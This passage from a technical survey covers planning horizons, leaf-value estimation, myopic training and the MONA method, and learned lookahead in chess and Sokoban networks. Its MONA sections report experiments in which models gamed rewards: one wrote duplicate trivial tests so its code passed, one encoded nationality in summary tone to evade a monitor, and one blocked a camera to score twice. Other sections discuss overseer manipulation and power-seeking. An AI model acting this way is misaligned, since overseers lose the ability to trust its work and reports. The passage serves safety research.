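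A fraction γ^H of the total discount weight lies beyond the window. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists settings of H = 3 and γ = 0.99 for TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, which puts 97% of the weight beyond the window. Getting half of the weight inside the window would take a horizon of 69 steps. The leaf's share of an actual score also depends on when the rewards arrive. With H = 5 and γ = 0.9, 59% of the weight lies beyond the window, but the whole score for Build comes from the leaf. As with the braking car's terminal set, H alone therefore doesn't show how far ahead the planner takes outcomes into account.

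### What errors in the leaf value cost

In practice leaf values are estimates. Suppose each one is within ε of the exact value and the world model is perfect. Three steps give a limit on how much reward the agent can lose:

1. The planner multiplies the leaf value by γ^H, so its score for each first action is off by at most γ^H·ε.
2. At worst, it overrates an inferior action by that amount and underrates the best action by the same amount. One decision can then cost up to 2γ^H·ε.
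3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, and a loss t steps from now counts γ^t as much. The total loss is therefore at most 2γ^H·ε·(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is

2γ^H·ε/(1−γ).

A plain cutoff is the special case in which every leaf value is zero. The largest possible error is then Rmax/(1−γ), and the formula becomes 2γ^H·Rmax/(1−γ)², the same bound that *Graph Sparse Sampling* gives for a cutoff.

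Small errors in leaf values can completely change the agent's behaviour. In the Work and Build example with H = 5 and γ = 0.9, suppose the planner values the leaf after five steps of building at 32.0 instead of 32.8, and the leaf after one step of work and four of building at 30.3 instead of 29.5. Building at once then scores 18.90 and working first scores 18.91. The agent works for a step, replans with the same result, and so never builds. It ends up with 10 instead of 19.4, a loss of 9.4, which is almost exactly what the formula allows for ε = 0.8.

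If both leaf values had been 0.8 too high, the planner would have made the right choice. An error shared by every leaf does not change how plans of the same length rank, so a planner can work well even when its estimates are far from the true values.

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* predicts that even a few steps of lookahead will correct much of the error in a leaf value, and treats the leaf value rather than the horizon as the main thing to design. The correction the formula guarantees depends on γ. Going from one step to five lowers the limit on the error by 34% when γ = 0.9, but going from one step to three lowers it by only 2% when γ = 0.99. Experiments can show larger improvements because real errors rarely combine in the worst way.

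Some published versions of this limit are smaller because their denominator is 1 − γ^H instead of 1 − γ. That denominator fits an agent that carries out all H actions before it plans again, because it makes the mistake only once every H steps.

### When the world model is wrong too

Suppose the world model has a chance of at most m of predicting the wrong next state at each simulated step. The chance that the simulation has gone wrong after t steps is then at most t·m. The planner looks up its leaf value at the last state of the plan, which is the least reliable one.

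Lin and colleagues give a limit on how far this can put a plan's score off:

m·(Rmax·(γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1)·γ^(H−1)) + H·γ^H·Vmax)

where Vmax is the largest possible leaf value. If Vmax is Rmax/(1−γ), this simplifies to (1−γ^H)·K, where K = m·γ·Rmax/(1−γ)². K is the error the planner would make if it simulated for ever with the flawed model. Adding it to the leaf error gives a total loss of at most

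2·(γ^H·ε + (1−γ^H)·K)/(1−γ).

The part in brackets is a weighted average of the leaf error ε and the model error K. As H grows, weight moves from ε to K, so a longer window helps if ε is larger than K and hurts if it is smaller. The table shows the limit for γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a model that is wrong at most once in a thousand steps. These values give K = 0.09 and a largest possible discounted total reward of 10.

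| H | Largest loss if leaf errors reach 0.3 | Largest loss if leaf errors reach 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

According to this formula, the best horizon is always either very short or very long, but experiments often find one in between, such as the 6 to 14 steps in *HaM-World*. This is probably because learned models are quite accurate for the first few steps and then get worse quickly, whereas the formula assumes the same error rate at every step.

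Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result and note that engineers usually know neither error, so they can't calculate the best H. Their planner instead takes a weighted average of the scores from every lookahead length between 0 and H. Early in training, it gives most weight to the long lookaheads. As the learned values improve, it shifts weight to the short ones, so the agent relies less on simulation although H stays the same. In simulated manipulation tasks, this planner did about as well with a badly wrong model as a planner that had the true model.

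### How leaf values come to contain long-run reward

With the Bellman update (reward plus γ times the next state's value), an agent can learn the value of an endless stream of rewards without simulating more than one step at a time. Suppose the agent has finished building and receives a reward of 5 per step, and its first estimate of that state's value is 0. With γ = 0.9, repeated updates raise the estimate to 5, then 9.5, then 13.6, and eventually close to 50. The updates also carry this value back through the stages of building, one at a time, to the first step.

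Estimating leaf values requires data about later states, from experience or from the world model. An agent that has never built anything may have a poor estimate of what building is worth.

Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, speed up the process by updating over several steps at once. In one test, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright but is too weak to do so without first rocking it back and forth. Their method starts with leaf values of zero and solves ten-step planning problems from 500 sampled states. It trains a neural network on the resulting costs, uses that network for the leaf values in the next round, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each round adds ten steps to what the leaf values cover, so by the end they could in principle account for 10,000 steps. The method uses no discount factor, and the total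 cost stays finite because a pendulum balanced upright adds no cost.

Leaf values can also come from other planning methods. Hatch and Boots take them from a route planner that searches backwards from the goal, building a tree of paths and recording the remaining distance at each point. This takes much less computation than learning them, but the controller has to stay near the tree, because a plan that ends too far from any recorded point gets an infinite cost.

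A walking humanoid robot may have to build up momentum before it reaches a steep slope, so a planner with a short horizon needs some guidance about what comes later. *Online Multi-Contact Receding Horizon Planning via Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests two substitutes for an exact leaf value. The first is a longer lookahead that uses a simplified model of the robot's motion. The second is a network that predicts an intermediate goal, such as where the robot should be after the next few steps, and plans are scored by how well they reach it. The second method was faster, and 95% to 98.6% of its planning cycles finished in time.

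### Changing the horizon and the leaf value separately

In *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Pajarinen and Peters (2019) compared learned leaf values with leaf values of zero on simulated robots, at horizons of 2, 5 and 20. Learned values did better at each horizon. With learned values, a horizon of 5 did about as well as a horizon of 20. Hong and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors that build up over longer simulations.

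Jordana and colleagues tested the effect of the leaf value on a real industrial arm that had to move back and forth between two targets with a thin rod between them. Both versions of the controller looked half a second ahead, but only one had a leaf value. The version without it got stuck trying to pass under the rod, while the other went over the rod and reached the target. The detour took more speed and effort, so costs rose faster at first in exchange for a later benefit beyond the half-second window. A plain cutoff prevents this trade-off in the Build example.

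With the learned leaf value still in use, lengthening the horizon from one step to ten lowered the pendulum's total cost from 4.57 to 4.50. Twenty steps lowered it to 4.41, about 3.5% below the one-step cost. On a simulated arm, longer horizons helped even when the network had learned from near-exact values, because it was too limited to reproduce them perfectly.

When the researchers tilted the rod in ways the network had not seen in training, the real arm sometimes got stuck again, but it still avoided collisions. The leaf value was no longer a useful guide to the distant future, but the short simulation still enforced the limits over the next half second.

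Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter*, compared two leaf values of different quality. A simulated robot hand had to push a box to a target without displacing the boxes around it, which typically took 20 to 30 actions. The first leaf value came from a network that had learned from complete plans made by a slower planner. The second was the same network after further training by reinforcement learning. These are the success rates when the simulation matched the task exactly:

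| Lookahead | First leaf value | Improved leaf value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 52% |
| 3 steps, 3 simulated plans | 78% | 89% |
| 6 steps, 6 simulated plans | 88% | 94% |

With three steps of lookahead, the better-trained leaf value did as well as the first one did with six, and took 8 seconds of computation per task instead of 18. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the number of simulated plans also changed.

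Bejjani and colleagues gave the robot a reward of −1 for every action until it reached its goal. With leaf values of zero, a six-step planner would therefore give every plan the same score whenever the goal was more than six steps away, though they did not test this.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and TD-MPC

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, runs a Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes, the network outputs an estimate of each position's value and probabilities for the next move. The probabilities guide the search towards promising moves, and the values score the leaves. The program trains on games against itself, and the value output learns to predict each game's final result.

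The program doesn't discount. These games give no reward before the end, so r₀ to r_(H−1) are usually all zero, and the whole score comes from the leaf values unless the search reaches the end of the game. MuZero, a successor from 2020, replaced the exact rules of the game with a learned world model, which also let it play Atari games.

The TD-MPC family applies the same idea to robots with continuous movements. TD-MPC2 compresses each observation into a list of numbers and learns a world model that predicts how that list will change. It searches for a plan much as the planner in *HaM-World* does, with 512 candidate sequences of three actions and a learned leaf value at the end of each. A separate network, the *policy prior*, suggests some of the candidates.

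Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, point out that the leaf value in such planners estimates how much reward the policy prior would earn from the leaf state onward. But the planner will still be choosing the actions, and it may behave quite differently from the prior, so the leaf value may not match the reward the planner would earn.

DPMPC addresses this by making the prior imitate the planner more closely. Separate runs of the planner from the same state can choose different good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Earlier priors used a single bell curve, which can't represent both options well, so DPMPC uses a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators. On seven tasks with a simulated humanoid, it scored 12% higher than BOOM, the next-best planner, and 131% higher than TD-MPC2.

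### Exchanging search for training

If training can make leaf values reflect long-run consequences, a well-trained program should need less search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested this with AlphaZero on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies throughout training. The copies trained on 9×9 boards then played with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

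Ten times as much computation in training reduced the search computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. A program that searches a tree of 150 positions could therefore be replaced by one with ten times the training and a tree of about 10. This trade-off holds down to a tree of one position, where the program plays without search.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search has to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them. The experiment covers only one game and measures the size of the search tree rather than its depth, but it suggests that a limit on search may restrict an agent less as its training continues.

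### Planners that seek out overestimated leaves

A planner picks the plan with the highest score, so it is likely to pick one whose leaf value is too high. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and each leaf estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but in 1,023 of 1,024 cases at least one is too high, and the planner chooses a plan with such an estimate.

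Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the rewards its policy prior actually earned:

| Task | Dimensions of each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, slide task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

An agent would normally correct such errors by visiting the overrated states and finding them worse than expected. Lin and colleagues show with a small example how lookahead can prevent this. An agent that plans one step ahead can end in one of two places, and it overrates the worse one. Starting from the left, it learns enough from the simulated step to choose the better place every time, so it never visits the worse one and never corrects its estimate. Starting from the right, it goes to the worse place because of the same error. An agent without lookahead would have made the mistake from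 the left as well, and learned from it.

Looking further ahead helped somewhat on the humanoid running task. With H = 1, the overestimate grew at a nearly constant rate over two million training steps. With H = 3, it grew faster at first and then slowed down, and the agent eventually performed better.

Lin and colleagues changed the training of the policy prior so that it stays close to the actions the planner had taken, which makes the value estimates depend less on unfamiliar actions. The change took fewer than ten lines of code, greatly reduced the overestimates, and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return on 14 humanoid tasks. A version in which the prior simply copied the planner did almost as well on the two tasks where they tried it.

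Later planners still had large errors. Ye and Elsheikh compared value estimates with the rewards each planner earned on the humanoid running task:

| Planner | Average error after 0.4 million steps | After 1.2 million | After 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC | 82% | 55% | 76% |
| BOOM | 69% | 59% | 29% |
| DPMPC | 51% | 6.5% | 6.8% |

These figures include errors in both directions, so they don't show how often the estimates were too high. They are also measured against the planner's own rewards, so they aren't directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' percentages.

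A planner's performance also depends on how it generates candidate action sequences. Hong and colleagues found that random sequences led to leaf values about as high as those from a trained policy's sequences, but planning with the random sequences performed worse. They suspect that random actions lead the simulation into states where the value estimate is too high. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans with actions close to those of its policy, partly to avoid using the world model in unfamiliar situations. The paper also suggests that frequent replanning may reduce the harm from value errors.

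A planner can also lower the scores of leaves whose values are uncertain. The planner in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) has several networks estimate each leaf value and subtracts a penalty that grows with their disagreement. The paper treats disagreement as only a rough sign of error. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and the planner would then apply little or no penalty.

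## Leaf values that leave out the distant future or take it from people

A leaf value that estimates all later reward makes even a five-step planner far-sighted. To keep the planner short-sighted, a designer can set the leaf value to zero, a hand-written score, or an estimate of the rewards over a fixed number of steps. The designer can also have people judge how useful each action will be later. Each option reduces performance somewhat and still leaves some way for long-term aims to influence the agent.

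### Leaf values of zero

A five-step planner with leaf values of zero ignores rewards after step five, so it turns down Build and can't rank plans whose rewards all arrive later.

An agent that ignores the distant future can still affect it by accident. If it opens a bank account because today's task requires one, it still has the account next month. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent looking M steps ahead can carry out a scheme longer than M steps if the first part is also rewarded within M steps. They consider such an agent much less dangerous than one that searches for these schemes.

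A longer window doesn't always earn more reward either. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns the highest possible total, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one route and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce these totals. The better route has the higher reward over one step (1 against −1) but the lower total over two (−9 against 9).

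### Hand-written scores

Even a simple count of chess pieces is partly a forecast. A queen traditionally counts for 9 points because it usually helps later in the game, though it is worth nothing once the game is over.

The same can happen with Work and Build. Suppose a five-step planner without discounting gets 2 points at the leaf for each building step it has completed. Five steps of building then score 10 and five steps of work score 5, so the planner builds. Any credit above 1 point per step has this effect, even if the finished factory would produce nothing.

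A score for money, computing power or access to other systems is riskier, because these are useful mainly for what an agent can do with them later. An agent with H = 1 and a score for money will take any chance to collect more at the next step, although none of its plans includes spending it. But it won't invest 10 now to receive 100 in ten steps, because that lowers the score at the end of its window.

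A designer can limit the score to things people want for their own sake, such as a clean floor. That removes the direct reward for collecting resources, but it also gives the planner less guidance on long tasks.

### Values that cover a fixed number of steps

A leaf value can also estimate the rewards from the next K steps only. Write V_k(s) for the most reward an agent can get in k steps from state s. Then

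V₀(s) = 0 and V_k(s) = the highest available value of r + V_(k−1)(s′),

where r is the reward for an action and s′ is the state it leads to. If these values are exact, a planner with H steps and a leaf value of V_K makes the same choices as a plain cutoff at H + K steps. For example, a planner with H = 5 still chooses Work when K = 6 but switches to Build when K = 7, because a plain cutoff favours Build from 12 steps onwards.

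Training can easily remove this limit by accident. To keep it, the designer needs a separate estimate for each number of remaining steps, or one network that takes that number as an input. If the code uses a single estimate on both sides of the formula, the estimate covers more future steps with each round of updates. This is how the pendulum controller of Jordana and colleagues reached 10,000 steps after 1,000 rounds.

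The limit also restricts only when a reward arrives, not what the reward is for. An agent that earns points for signing a contract gets them immediately, even though the contract may matter for years.

### Ideal values make a short-sighted agent far-sighted

A designer who wants a one-step agent to do well on long tasks can reward each action with the value that an ideal long-horizon agent would give it. With γ = 0.9, that value is 19.4 for building at once and 1 + 0.9 × 19.4 = 18.4 for working one step first, so the one-step agent builds, as a planner with exact leaf values does. It also acts as the ideal agent would in every other state.

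This argument comes from online discussions of short-sighted agents. A short-sighted copy of a long-horizon agent will seize power if the original would, and adds no safety if the original is already safe. The short window therefore helps only if the designer can get the leaf values in a more trustworthy way than long-horizon optimisation, which can turn a small mistake in the reward into a large mistake in the values. People could instead score possible actions directly.

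Farquhar and colleagues prove the same equivalence for ideal scores. They also prove that if the scores are an expert's exact values, meaning the total reward the expert would earn after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert never starts building but would finish a factory that someone else had started. From a site with one step done, the expert would earn 21.5. The one-step agent compares 0.9 × 21.5 = 19.4 for Build with 10 for Work and starts building. If the expert wouldn't finish the factory, Build would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent would work.

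### Objections to short-sighted training

Critics of short-sighted training, including the researcher Richard Ngo, doubt that human scores are worth the trouble. Their most practical objection is that scoring takes too much work. A developer can train a Go program on results just by checking who won, but training it on scores for single moves requires someone to know how good each move is. The same problem arises when an agent sends an email, because the reply often shows whether the email was a good idea.

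Defenders answer that when consequences take decades, someone has to forecast them anyway. They also hope overseers can use AI assistance to stay ahead of the agent they are training.

A second objection is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be any set of scores for actions, and define a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ · (the highest M available in the next state).

A long-horizon agent with reward R values each action at exactly M(s, a), so it chooses the same actions as a one-step agent with scores M. In the Build example, the reward for working is 18.4 − 0.9 × 19.4 ≈ 1, and the reward for the first step of building is 19.4 − 0.9 × 21.5 ≈ 0, matching the original rewards. Critics conclude that training on scores has no built-in safety advantage.

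Defenders accept the formula but expect people to make different mistakes with the two kinds of feedback. In a well-known case, a program learned to drive a racing boat in circles because it earned points for hitting targets along the way. A person scoring each action would probably not have approved of the circles. Critics reply that a person watching that closely could have corrected the reward too.

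The hardest objection concerns manipulation. In an example that *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts from Ngo, an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. Reading the propaganda may persuade the overseer to approve, but an overseer who doesn't read it is worse at predicting the novel's effects. If overseers reject whatever they can't assess, the agent can take only actions with obvious and immediate benefits.

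Writing one paragraph at a time doesn't fully solve this, because the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book to judge the first paragraph. Critics argue that a forecast detailed enough to train a capable agent might also be detailed enough to reproduce the propaganda. This depends on whether manipulation requires more detail than ordinary planning does, which nobody in the debate has measured.

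Both sides agree that short-sighted training can still produce an agent that thinks ahead. If an overseer scores actions by their likely consequences, the agent can earn high scores by working out those consequences itself.

### MONA's training rule

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", puts an overseer's forecast in the place of the leaf value. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, but a MONA agent learns to maximise only

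r + A,

where r is the reward for the current step and A is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

The agent still carries out whole tasks during training. For the neural-network agents, the researchers then cut each run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and train on each step separately. A high reward at step two therefore never reinforces what the agent did at step one.

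Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through several steps that wouldn't work separately.

Another version adds up the rewards of M steps before the approval. A longer window usually makes the agent more capable but also gives it more room for multi-step hacks.

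### Tests written by the agent being tested

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then code that passed them. Another copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on the share of tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

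After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program passed by returning the list unchanged, while the MONA model's program sorted the list.

Both models received the same feedback, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code could reinforce the choice of tests. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on held-out tests.

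The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They think this affected how it explored and learned, so the experiment is better evidence that the cheating can happen than of how often it would happen in normal training.

### Loan decisions with hidden information

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score was 0.4 without using nationality and 1 with it.

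The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4, while the monitor found almost nothing. The model encoded applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. For one Welsh applicant, whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary described her debt ratio as very low. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the summary included a warning about her extremely low margin. Changing nationalities sharply reduced the model's score. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing nationalities made no difference.

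The penalty may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the model still left nationality out. They suspect the model already avoided the subject before this training.

They also tested whether the cheating needed two coordinated steps by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the untrained copy could use the hidden signal about as well as the trained model. Later, the trained model did better, which suggests that its two steps had adapted to each other.

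### Blocking the camera

The third experiment uses a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent can push two boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, but the designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. The agent can get both boxes into the hole by first pushing one in front of the camera.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated success rates from the original team's published data and then tested approval from a trained model:

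| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The exact approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. The 99.9% result therefore shows that an agent can learn from good approval, but not that people can provide it. MONA also removed the cheating from an agent that started out cheating every time, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering how to cheat.

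Farquhar and colleagues also varied the window and added random errors to the approval. Longer windows led to more cheating, while larger errors made the agent need a longer window to do the task well. Even with large errors, some window lengths gave good performance without cheating. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer window to solve the task, but it cheated less than with very inaccurate approval. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it began to cheat. A designer who doesn't know how long the shortest hack is can't use this relationship to choose a safe window.

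For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple models, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The table shows the best learned-approval run, which trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most settings had only one run. The 0% is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the whole task has little opportunity to cheat.

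### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could avoid difficult forecasts by waiting to see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan experiment. An untrained copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because this led the copy to the right answers. Training was still short-sighted, but the approval for the first step now depended on the later reward.

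Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can mislead the overseer about this action |
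| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | The forecasters may expect a high reward without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Most hacks pay off again, except those the simulator can't reproduce |
| The overseer uses the real outcome | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

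The main experiments used the second method. The ranking is based mostly on argument rather than measurement, and nobody has yet tested the whole range in a realistic setting.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

MONA can't easily teach an agent a good plan that its overseers don't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rejected it. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They intend it for much more capable systems whose cheating people could no longer detect.

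MONA also does nothing about cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but MONA did not. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge and too small to do serious damage.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah discuss the method's limits in a blog post about the paper. A commenter asked whether an agent that uses a computer would just learn to impress its judges. Shah replied that a careless overseer might approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, but would then approve going back, so the agent would be slow but still useful. He also recommended showing the overseer each click's immediate result. This answer addresses a weak agent's honest mistakes better than a strong agent's deliberate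 deception.

The post also warns that steps that each look best to people could still add up to a harmful plan. An agent could also have long-term goals that training never rewarded, and act now to commit its later selves to them. The post connects this concern to Ngo's critique.

Approval could even encourage such goals. Carlsmith expects models to be more likely to learn goals that extend beyond the training episode when developers train them to pursue long-term aims, whether in long episodes or in short ones designed to produce long-term optimisation. An overseer who approves actions for their value years later may be training a model in the second way. The MONA experiments did not test for this, because they measured whether agents cheated on the task and not what goals the agents had learned.

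## Lookahead that networks learn without an explicit search

A planning horizon limits how far ahead a planner's code simulates the future, but not what its neural network computes. A program that carries out its network's preferred action without any search could still choose Build over Work if the network had learned to predict what happens at step ten.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without an explicit search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one copy of the engine about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict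 these estimates. To play, the program picks the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without simulating any replies.

The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs it reached only 2299, possibly because programs take advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes and don't resign when they are losing. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with a search of 400 simulations per move. The network can't have done this by memorizing the positions, because only 1.33% of them were in the training data.

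The network had a weakness that resembles the procrastination of some receding-horizon controllers. The training data recorded a 100% chance of winning whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, whether the checkmate took three moves or five. The program therefore sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them, and could end up with a draw. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99%, so the program had some help from search in positions it was already winning.

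The network might play well by working through lines of play internally or by recognising patterns that usually go with good moves. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 layers solved 40–55%. Extra layers allow more consecutive steps of computation, which lookahead would need, but they can also help with recognising patterns. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which method it uses.

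### What probes and interventions can prove

Each layer of a network turns its input into numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations, such as the move the network will make two turns later. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information about that fact. But the probe may have computed the answer itself, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe that gets only the raw input or the activations of an untrained network.

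Even a good probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Suppose a network has to choose between Work and Build. A probe might read from its activations when the factory would be finished, even if the network would choose Work regardless of the finish time.

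An *intervention* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing them and checking whether the output changes as expected. Researchers can set an activation to zero (*ablation*), replace it with one from a run on a different input (*activation patching*), or push the activations in a chosen direction (*steering*). If changing the activations that represent a future move also changes the present move, the network was probably relying on them. The main alternative explanation is that the change disrupted the network in general, so researchers also try random changes of a similar size.

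A failed intervention is weaker evidence. The network may store the same information in several places, so changing one of them has little effect.

Both methods can show that a network represents a plan and acts on it. It takes further evidence to show that the network *searches*, meaning that it generates several plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

### Future moves inside a chess network

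Leela Chess Zero combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for a future move in the activations of the square where the piece would land. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a smaller version of it doesn't, because such puzzles are more likely to require lookahead.

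In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and on the third ply White's rook gives checkmate on h4. For each puzzle, the researchers changed the position slightly so that the best move was different. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the network's run on the original.

In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third ply lands had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential square other than that one, the changed square, and the square where the first ply lands would reduce it only to about 37%.

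Transformers use a mechanism called attention to pass information between positions, and one attention value often carried information from the third ply's landing square to the first's. Setting this value to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe of the trained network predicted the third ply with 92% accuracy, while a probe of an untrained network predicted the landing square alone with 15% accuracy.

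Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs that the network looks ahead to the fifth and seventh plies. The seventh, which is the player's fourth move, seems to be close to the network's limit. Cruz also found that the network considers more than one line of play. When there were two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other. The strength of the effects varied a lot with the type of position, so the network has no single lookahead depth to compare with a depth setting.

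Leela's developers trained the network to match the results of tree searches, which may be how it learned to look ahead. A program that plays the network's top-ranked move has no search in its code, but that move can still depend on what would happen several plies later.

### When the network finds a move and doesn't play it

Lookahead inside a network doesn't always determine its output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first, but the network's final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using the same kind of filters as Jenner and colleagues. Almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

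The lookahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. A probe could still predict the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and interventions had similar but somewhat smaller effects. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quieter one. Its last layers favoured cautious play, which is often sensible in ordinary games.

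To test this explanation, the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

The network was not trained to make these mistakes. When the researchers ran the forgotten puzzles through the tree search that produces Leela's training data, the search put an average of 93% of its simulations on the right move. The network had apparently carried over a preference from ordinary positions to rare ones where that preference is wrong.

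### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a Sokoban-playing network that runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory from one move to the next. It learns from reward alone, and its code contains no world model or search.

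In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a short route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one.

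The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. In levels made with a short and a long route, the agent normally took the short one. They altered its activations to represent "never" on the squares of the short route and to represent the first step of the long one.

| Choice of route | Agent takes the long route after the intervention | After a random change of similar size |
|---|---|---|
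| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These figures are for the last of the three layers. Results for random changes varied widely between attempts, but the difference is still large, particularly for boxes. The agent's internal plan guided its later moves rather than just matching them.

In a similar network, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they found little evidence of search. The network sometimes replaced one plan with another, but they found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values. They have low confidence in this negative result because the network might compare plans in a way their tests missed.

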